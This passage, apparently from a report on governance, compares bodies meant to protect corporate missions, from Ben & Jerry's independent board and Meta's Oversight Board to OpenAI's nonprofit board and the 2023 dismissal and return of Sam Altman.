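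The Bancroft family obtained similar protection in 2007 before selling Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, to Murdoch's News Corporation. News Corporation agreed not to hire or dismiss the paper's top editor without the approval of a five-member special committee. The editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed. The committee learned of his exit only after he had agreed to go. It complained publicly that News Corporation should have involved it sooner, but did not get him back. It then approved the company's choice of successor, Robert Thomson, who had edited *The Times* for Murdoch.

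A rule on appointments is harder for an owner to get around, because the new editor needs the directors' approval however the old one left. When James Harding left *The Times* in December 2012, the independent directors declined to confirm the owner's candidate, John Witherow, as his replacement, partly because they feared that the company would merge the two papers. But Witherow ran the paper as acting editor until they approved him in September 2013.

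The 1981 conditions also depended on the government's willingness to enforce them. In 2022 ministers released the company from them at its request.

### What Ben & Jerry's kept when it was sold

In 2000, the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for political activism. Ben Cohen, one of the company's two founders, put the sale agreement on the court record in *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022).

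The agreement gave the new subsidiary an 11-member board. Seven seats belonged to independent directors, known as Class I directors, who chose their own successors. A separate organization, Meadowbrook Lane, chose two members and Unilever chose one. The chief executive held the last seat.

Directors served one-year terms, which would score badly on an index of formal independence, but the independent directors were strongly protected. They picked the candidates for their own seats each year, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

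The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found that the step would harm the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and had the final say on the annual business plan. It could also hire and dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board, so the person who had to carry out the board's wishes depended on Unilever for the job.

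Unilever also kept some control over money for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity. The agreement required charitable contributions of at least $1.1 million a year, which the board could direct to the foundation. After ten years, Unilever could stop contributing if it no longer found the foundation's activities "reasonably acceptable."

Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's lawyer on the deal, thought the board would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The brief comes from one side of a lawsuit, and much of what it alleges is disputed.

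### Ice cream in the West Bank

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand and trademark rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling the ice cream there. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal as a breach of the 2000 agreement.

The agreement let the board prevent uses of the trademark that would harm the brand, which seemed to give the independent directors a good case. But that clause restrained the chief executive, not the parent company, which was making the sale. A judge declined to suspend the deal while the case went on, so delay helped Unilever, much as it helped the president in the lawsuits over dismissed commissioners.

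The two sides settled in December 2022. The board lost on the decision that had started the dispute. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that ice cream sales continued across Israel and the West Bank. In return, Unilever gave a second written promise to respect the board's authority and agreed to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, according to the directors' brief.

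Despite that promise, the independent directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if they published it. They later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post criticizing President Trump on his inauguration day in 2025.

The directors also allege that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, to "fix your board" or lose his job, and that another executive told Stever to limit the board's access to managers. In March 2025 Unilever gave the board four days to respond to a plan to replace him. If these allegations are true, Unilever could weaken the board without changing its formal powers, by controlling the chief executive it relied on for information and action. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says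 that Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

The foundation also came under financial pressure. The brief states that the foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years without an audit. Unilever demanded an audit during the lawsuit and withheld most of a payment due in May 2025 until the audit was over. An owner may reasonably want to audit a charity it funds, but the timing made the audit look like a response to the lawsuit.

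### A nine-year limit for directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on December 6, 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Nine days later, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Ben & Jerry's had removed the chair of its independent board, Anuradha Mittal, under new rules that included a nine-year term limit. She had joined the board in 2007 and chaired it since 2018. Earlier that month, she had said she would not resign under pressure.

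The limit counted years directors had already served. If the nine years had started when the rule took effect, Mittal could have stayed until 2034. Two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, also became ineligible. According to the directors' brief, Magnum also required members to sign a new code of conduct and refused to seat Chris Miller, a former employee whom the independent directors had nominated and ter Kulve had already welcomed.

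By late January 2026, six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board had gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

The term limit was clearly the means of removing Mittal, but the two sides disagree about whether it was meant to remove him and whether it was legal. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever calls the changes a lawful application of governance rules, while the directors call them a purge. There is a respectable case for term limits, since the British corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a possible threat to a director's independence, and investors appear to value long-serving directors less.

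But those concerns are about directors who grow too close to managers, and nobody accused Mittal of that. Magnum instead called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

If Magnum's accusations are accurate, it had a good reason to want to replace the chair. But the 2000 agreement left that judgment to her fellow independent directors, and a retroactive limit let Magnum remove her without persuading them. Removing her was likely at least part of the limit's purpose, given this effect, its timing and her earlier refusal to resign.

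The legal question is whether making a sitting director ineligible counts as removal. The agreement banned removal without a request from the other directors, but it did not expressly forbid new eligibility rules. The defendants argue that they amended the bylaws properly and that the directors waived their objections. The directors reply that the ban would be worthless if the owner could get the same result by disqualifying them. Their reading seems closer to the clause's purpose, although a more careful drafter would have required the independent directors' consent to any change in eligibility.

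### Who could go to court

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He acknowledged that the board's authority over the company was "in tension" with the limits on its directors' power to sue, according to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026).

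The problem comes from a clause near the end of the 2000 agreement that lists who besides the parties may enforce it. Individual directors may enforce the rules on appointment and removal. Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman may together enforce promises about jobs and operations in Vermont, and Unilever's subsidiary must pay their reasonable legal fees. Nobody on the list may enforce the clauses that make the board responsible for the mission and the brand.

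That left the parties themselves, which after the sale were Ben & Jerry's and the Unilever subsidiary that owned it. Ben & Jerry's had the right to complain, but its complaint would be against its own owner. Magnum could even ask the court to drop Ben & Jerry's from the case, and Mishra (2026), in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, reports that the judge agreed.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments that they say Unilever missed. The judge has not decided either claim, and any victory would come long after the directors lost their seats.

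Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have decades of experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. The company also said it intended to replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

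The agreement lets sitting independent directors choose new ones, but by January none were left. The new directors' backgrounds suggest that they share the old board's values, but they also know what happened to their predecessors. A public statement issued despite Magnum's attempts to stop it would be a clearer sign of their independence.

The structure lasted for more than 20 years, though Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether it was ever built to last. In their brief, the directors credit the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards against genetically modified ones. Unilever may have found these decisions easier to accept because they suited a brand whose values help it charge high prices. The serious conflict came when the board took a position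 that exposed the whole group to political and commercial retaliation.

### Foundations that own companies

In Denmark, foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Researchers call these owners industrial foundations. A founder gives shares to the foundation permanently, and its board votes them according to a charter. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and its board typically selects its own new members. Under the charter, the board's job is usually to look after the company and give part of the profits to causes such as research.

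Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company succeeds. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have tested this for two decades. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. In 2018 Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn reported that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to an often quoted figure from this research, about 60% of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

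The survival figure probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to donate companies that are already successful, so weak companies often fail before they can enter the comparison. Part of the difference also arises because many companies stop existing separately when they are taken over, whereas a foundation can refuse to sell.

Low turnover among managers is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that foundations are patient with managers who have long-term plans or that they are slow to dismiss bad ones. The performance results count against the second explanation, at least on average. But none of these measures shows whether a company kept to a mission that cost it money, which is what the Ben & Jerry's board was trying to achieve.

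Thomsen and the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the company, for example when different people sat on the two boards. When the same people sit on both, they have to judge their own decisions. The finding fits the evidence on companies' nominating committees.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

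The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but controls about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than publicly traded shares. In 2025 the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, but the board preferred a more gradual change.

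On October 21, 2025, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

The change took less than four weeks and needed no lawsuit, while the Ben & Jerry's directors were still arguing about procedure almost two years after they sued. However, the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted because it thought the company was performing badly as a business, not to protect patients or research from commercial pressure. The episode shows that a foundation with enough votes can impose its will, but not that it would do so at the expense of profit.

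It also reduced managerial distance, because the same person now led both boards. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's chair will have to judge a board that he also leads.

### The attorney general and the chocolate company

Milton Hershey, who founded the Hershey chocolate company, left his fortune to a trust for a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust held about a third of the company's shares and more than three-quarters of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, which is a risky way to fund a school, so the trustees decided to look for a buyer.

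Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the town's factories. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court, and in early September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from completing a sale. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. The state legislature then made it harder for a trust to give up control of a company through such a sale.

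The attorney general may not have protected the mission. The trust existed for the school, and a sale at a high price might have served its pupils well. Fisher was also running for governor, and opponents of the sale could vote for him. In 2008, the legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from the share price that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. They put the trust's loss at roughly $850 million. These figures exclude what the town would have lost if a buyer had closed factories, and the offer might have fallen through anyway.

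Fourteen years later, the attorney general's office negotiated ten-year term limits for the trustees after complaints about their conduct and pay. The rule closely resembled the one at Ben & Jerry's and also forced out sitting members, but it came from a public official with a legal duty to supervise charities, not from the company the trustees oversaw. The two cases suggest that who can add a term limit matters more than whether the charter contains one.

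### A power to object and a power to vote

| Body | Main power | Outside enforcer | Result when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Newspapers' independent directors | Approve editors' appointments and dismissals | Government ministers | The editor resigned in 1982; the directors delayed a successor's confirmation in 2013 |
| Dow Jones special committee | Approve the top editors' appointments and dismissals | None | Learned of the editor's exit after he had agreed to go |
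| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Block some decisions and choose successors | None | Failed to stop sales in the West Bank, then lost their seats |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% of the votes | Danish Business Authority | Replaced most of the company's independent directors within weeks |
| Hershey Trust | More than three-quarters of the votes | Pennsylvania attorney general | Tried to sell the company and gave up after a court order |

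The bodies that could only object had to learn of a decision in time, and then find a court or a minister willing to stop it. Owners got around them by obtaining a resignation, acting through the parent company or changing the eligibility rules. Bodies with voting control had none of these problems. For example, the foundation can replace Novo Nordisk's directors if it disagrees with them.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two groups faced different opponents. Murdoch and Unilever had paid for the businesses and expected to run them. The Danish foundation and the Hershey Trust were themselves the controlling owners, so they had no hostile owner to resist. Founders who still control their company can give the votes to a trust before outside investors become too powerful, but those who have already sold the whole company usually cannot. Anthropic's founders did something similar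 by creating a special share class for their trust.

Votes protect a mission only if the people who cast them want to protect it. The seventeen trustees who controlled Hershey at first chose to sell it. An outside enforcer can help. The Danish Business Authority supervises industrial foundations and can dismiss unfit board members. State attorneys general supervise American charities and, in 2025, set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. At Ben & Jerry's, an official with the right to enforce the 2000 agreement would have avoided the dispute over who could sue. But an enforcer also brings political pressure, as Fisher's campaign for governor shows. British ministers eventually gave up their role at *The Times*.

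### Successes that nobody reports

These histories are a biased sample. Newspapers report when an owner forces out an editor or purges a board, but seldom when an owner drops an idea after talking privately with an independent director, or never raises it for fear of a refusal.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose protected bodies and owners have 100 disagreements, and the owner backs down in 80 of them. If the press reports 5% of those 80 and 90% of the other 20, readers will hear about 4 successes and 18 failures. The bodies will seem to fail 82% of the time, although they fail only 20% of the time.

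The work of a board that guards a company's mission is usually hidden from outsiders. Former directors of Ben & Jerry's claimed that its board had saved a factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, but they did so in a legal brief that they filed only because the board's relationship with Unilever had broken down. If the board and Unilever had kept settling such matters quietly, few outsiders would have known that the board had done anything.

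Reported cases can still show how owners have overcome protections, but not how often protections fail. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of protected bodies drawn up before any conflict arose, and minutes or interviews recording what each owner wanted. The Danish studies come closest because they include foundations that never made the news, but they measure companies' survival and profits, not the disagreements that foundations won.

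## Ethics and oversight boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Ben & Jerry's had an independent board because the people who sold the company demanded one. Several technology companies have set up oversight bodies though no seller or regulator required them to. In these cases, the company decides what the body may review and how long it lasts, unless it gives up those powers.

### Google's council and DeepMind's talks

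On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. Google's announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), listed eight members and four meetings planned for that year. The council could discuss Google's projects but not stop them.

Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google's staff had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The staff opposed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. The council had given no advice, so Google can't have closed it for giving unwelcome advice, but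 nothing in the council's design would have prevented Google from doing that.

DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, wanted something much stronger. Its founders gave up control when they sold it to Google in 2014, but Google promised them an ethics board, whose members it never named publicly. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one, and that senior Google executives would make up most of the board reviewing the ethics of DeepMind's work.

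### Axon's drone and xAI's legal status

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do it.

In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. This went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Within days, Axon had paused the project and nine of the 12 board members had resigned.

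The resignations drew attention to the dispute, but a member can resign only once. There was also a wider public outcry, so it is hard to know how much the board contributed to the pause. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the technology that Axon had dropped on the board's advice.

A company can also withdraw a commitment written into its legal form. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning its mission. Losing the status may have changed little in practice, since the duty to balance profit with a public purpose is weak. But xAI didn't need the consent of any protected body, so its controlling shareholders could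 end the commitment when they liked.

### How Meta protects its board's members

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and Russian interference in an American election. The board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its first members included former judges, law professors and a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

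Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has contributed. The board announced contributions of $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that employs the staff and pays the members, so Meta cannot cut a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling.

The Oversight Board (2025) sets out the other protections in its bylaws. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. They elect candidates for new seats by majority vote, and the trustees appoint or reject each one within 30 days. Renewal is automatic for members who have done the work in their contracts, so they have little need to please anyone to get a second term. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision about content.

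Meta can still influence membership, but only indirectly, by selecting the trustees. The six individual trustees named in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) included a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, who had reputations of their own to protect. The managers of the company that pays the members need the individual trustees' consent to remove anyone, but this safeguard adds little because the managers and the individual trustees are the same people.

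Members of Meta's Oversight Board have used their independence. In one of the first cases, Meta restored a post about breast cancer and argued that the board had nothing left to decide. The board took the case anyway, because Meta could otherwise avoid scrutiny by correcting each mistake once the board noticed it. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, concludes that the board's first few years largely dispelled fears that Meta would inevitably capture it. She is more critical of how the board used its independence. In 2021, for example, it upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but left Meta to decide whether to make the suspension permanent.

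### Binding rulings and optional advice

When the board rules on a post, Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The board's recommendations about Meta's general rules are not binding. Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days but can refuse to follow them.

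The board's binding power applies to very few posts. Users sent the board an average of 3,537 appeals a day in 2022, about 1.3 million in total. The board published just over 200 decisions in its first five years, roughly 40 a year, or one for every 32,000 appeals at the 2022 rate. Meta was acting on more than 35 million pieces of content a day in late 2022. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, told Platformer in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that individual decisions matter much by themselves. He sees each case mainly as a way to press for wider changes, on which the board can only advise.

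### How much of the advice Meta adopts

The board's published figures on its recommendations differ:

| Where the figure appears | Recommendations | Share adopted | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 annual report | 317 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Five-year report, December 2025 | More than 300 | 75% | "Implemented" |
| Home page, September 2026 | More than 250 | 60% | Implemented or in progress |

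The figure on the Oversight Board's home page is probably just out of date. The difference between the other two matters more. The percentage in the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* includes unfinished work and things Meta says it was doing anyway. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* gives almost the same percentage but describes all of it as implemented. The later report probably used the same broad definition and dropped the qualification.

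An adoption rate is also a poor measure of independence, because a board can raise it by recommending what the company will accept. The rate at which the board overturns Meta's decisions is a poor measure too, because it includes cases in which Meta agreed that its original decision was wrong. In 2022, Meta concluded that it had made a mistake in 32 of the 50 cases on the board's shortlist.

Douek complained that the board tracked whether Meta adopted its advice but not whether users were better off. The board has since published some evidence of effects. After Meta accepted that a slogan against Iran's supreme leader was political speech and not a threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also changed how it treated the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. Widely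 viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so news events could explain part of each increase, but the increases suggest that advice sometimes changed what millions of people could post.

Other recommendations count as adopted before anyone knows whether they work. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a framework to measure how well the company protects elections. Meta said in June 2025 that it had created one. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its enforcement worked.

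### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. These were among the largest changes to its content rules since the Oversight Board began work. Meta did not consult the board, and Platformer reported that the board was surprised by the announcement. The bylaws allow but do not require Meta to ask for the board's opinion before changing a policy.

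The board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. That April it sharply criticized the changes, although a divided board let Meta leave up posts targeting transgender people in two cases. It then said little as news emerged about sexualized conversations between Meta's chatbots and children, and about the company's income from fraudulent ads.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, thinks money partly explains this restraint. Members are well paid for part-time work, and she told Platformer that many would "rather not give up that paycheck". Carozza blamed the board's habit of acting like a court, which waits for cases and doesn't comment on other matters. Both explanations fit the board's silence, but the second also fits the fact that it spoke out more in 2026, when its funding was less secure.

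That June, the board questioned whether Meta treats users fairly when it closes their accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In September it warned of the risks of replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users, a change Meta planned to test in 16 Latin American countries. On October 20 the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for removing an account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement before the American midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his country's election. The bylaws did not oblige Meta to act on this criticism, or even to reply, because the board made it in a public statement rather than in a ruling or formal recommendation.

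### Who decides what the board may review

The board is free to criticize Meta partly because so much of the company's business is outside its remit. The 2025 bylaws exclude private messages, WhatsApp, items for sale on Marketplace and decisions about intellectual property. Advertisements appear in them only as something users may be able to appeal in the future. The board also has no power over the algorithms that determine which posts people see, although these probably affect public debate more than the removal of any single post.

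Douek describes the result as "fairly robust independence mechanisms within an extremely limited jurisdiction". She compares it with courts in authoritarian states, where rulers may leave judges fairly free but keep politically important matters away from them. The judges' independence gives the rulers credibility at little risk. Meta likewise needed a board that could rule against it, or the public would not have trusted the rulings, but it could choose which decisions to let the board overturn.

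The rules for changing the bylaws protect the board's existing powers better than this comparison suggests. Meta needs the trustees' agreement to amend the part that sets out its own commitments to the board, including the list of excluded content. It also cannot take away an authority it has already granted unless two-thirds of the board's members consent. The part that describes which posts users may appeal has no two-thirds rule, though the trustees must still approve Meta's changes. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), the board's founding charter can change only if the trustees, Meta and a majority of the members agree.

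These rules make it difficult for Meta to shrink the board's remit, but the board cannot expand it alone. Meta has expanded it several times. At first, users could appeal only when Meta removed a post, but since 2021 they have also been able to challenge decisions to leave one up. Meta later added Threads, and in 2026 it began a trial in which the board reviews decisions about whole accounts. None of these changes gave the board a vote on Meta's general policies.

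The board also depends on Meta for facts. It can ask for information beyond the standard case file, but Meta may refuse if it decides that the board doesn't reasonably need the information. So even a member with a secure seat may be unable to find out whether a mistaken content removal was a single error or part of a pattern.

### Money for the next term

An irrevocable trust protects only the money already in it. Meta decides how much to add, and under the bylaws it will base future funding on reports about how effective the board has been. The threat to the board is therefore that Meta will lose interest in keeping it, rather than that Meta will punish it for one ruling.

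In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year, signaled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. The cuts came after the board criticized Meta in April 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that Meta was retaliating, because it was also replacing human moderators with automated systems and looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure.

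On May 28, Carozza announced that Meta had committed enough additional money to keep the board running through 2028, but he did not give the amount. The previous commitment, from 2024, was for at least $30 million a year over three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Tolomia also cites a report that the sum for 2028 was smaller and that Meta had transferred only half of it.

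The board could depend less on Meta if it had other customers, and it has tried to find work with AI companies. Working for them would require changes to the board's legal documents, which Meta had not moved forward with by May 2026. According to an amendment published by Facebook (2020), the trustees can change the trust agreement only with the consent of Meta and of the trust company that helps administer it.

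## OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm, whereas Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts but has no say in who runs it. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to the mission. In the for-profit arm's operating agreement, OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

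On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board was harder for investors to pressure than almost any other company board. But after it dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, it agreed within five days to take him back.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six members at the time. On November 17, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as the board's chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave no examples.

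Much of the sworn evidence about the directors' reasons for voting against Altman comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023 and the others did not replace them, so the board shrank from nine members to six. On a nine-member board, the four votes against Altman would have been one short of a majority.

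Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. When a lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This testimony suggests that the directors had grounds for concern, though witnesses in a bitter lawsuit may have reasons to slant their accounts.

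They also had the legal power to act on it. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor who testified as Musk's expert on nonprofits, said a board may properly fire a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission.

### Why the board took him back

Investors applied pressure first. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reinstate him. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Up to this point the insulation rules had worked as intended, because investors had no vote on the board's decisions.

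Hours later, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and soon offered jobs to any colleagues who followed them. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to Altman's return.

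Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign much more believable. A mass resignation is usually hard to organize because the first people to leave risk their income without knowing whether others will follow. With a guaranteed job at Microsoft, an employee risked very little by signing.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. It is impossible to tell how many people signed for this reason, because they could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board for not explaining itself.

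The directors made their position worse by explaining so little, which left employees with little reason to take their side. Sutskever had given the other three a memo of about 50 pages, based largely on material from Murati, but employees did not see it. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect the executives who had given them evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

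The threat to leave, backed by Microsoft's offer, was probably decisive, because the directors had held out against investors until it came. It also gave them a reason, consistent with their duty, to reverse their decision. If nearly all the researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work at a company the nonprofit had no power over. Toner seems to have been more willing than most to accept that risk. According to Sutskever's deposition, when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with the mission.

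Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats as part of the settlement. Nobody had the power to remove them, but as with Harold Evans at *The Times*, protection from dismissal did not prevent resignation under pressure. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him, including Bret Taylor, who became chair.

The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that the review had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The company published a summary of the findings but not the full report, so outsiders cannot check that account.

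### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. According to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have become an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how Kathy Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pushed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. Their intervention resembled the one that stopped the sale of Hershey, except that they negotiated conditions instead of asking a court to block the deal.

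OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a new public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Subject | What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them while it holds a special share class, called Class N | The Foundation's board may give up those shares |
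| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own risk limits allow it | The details of its approval right, which are in a separate contract |
| The committee's chair | The chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings | Whether the other members may sit on both boards |
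| Outside enforcement | The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Whether the attorney general could stop the change, which may require a lawsuit |

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' returns at all. But Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for never publicly explaining how it interprets "safety and security". A director could treat the launch date of a new model as a commercial matter and weigh profit as usual.

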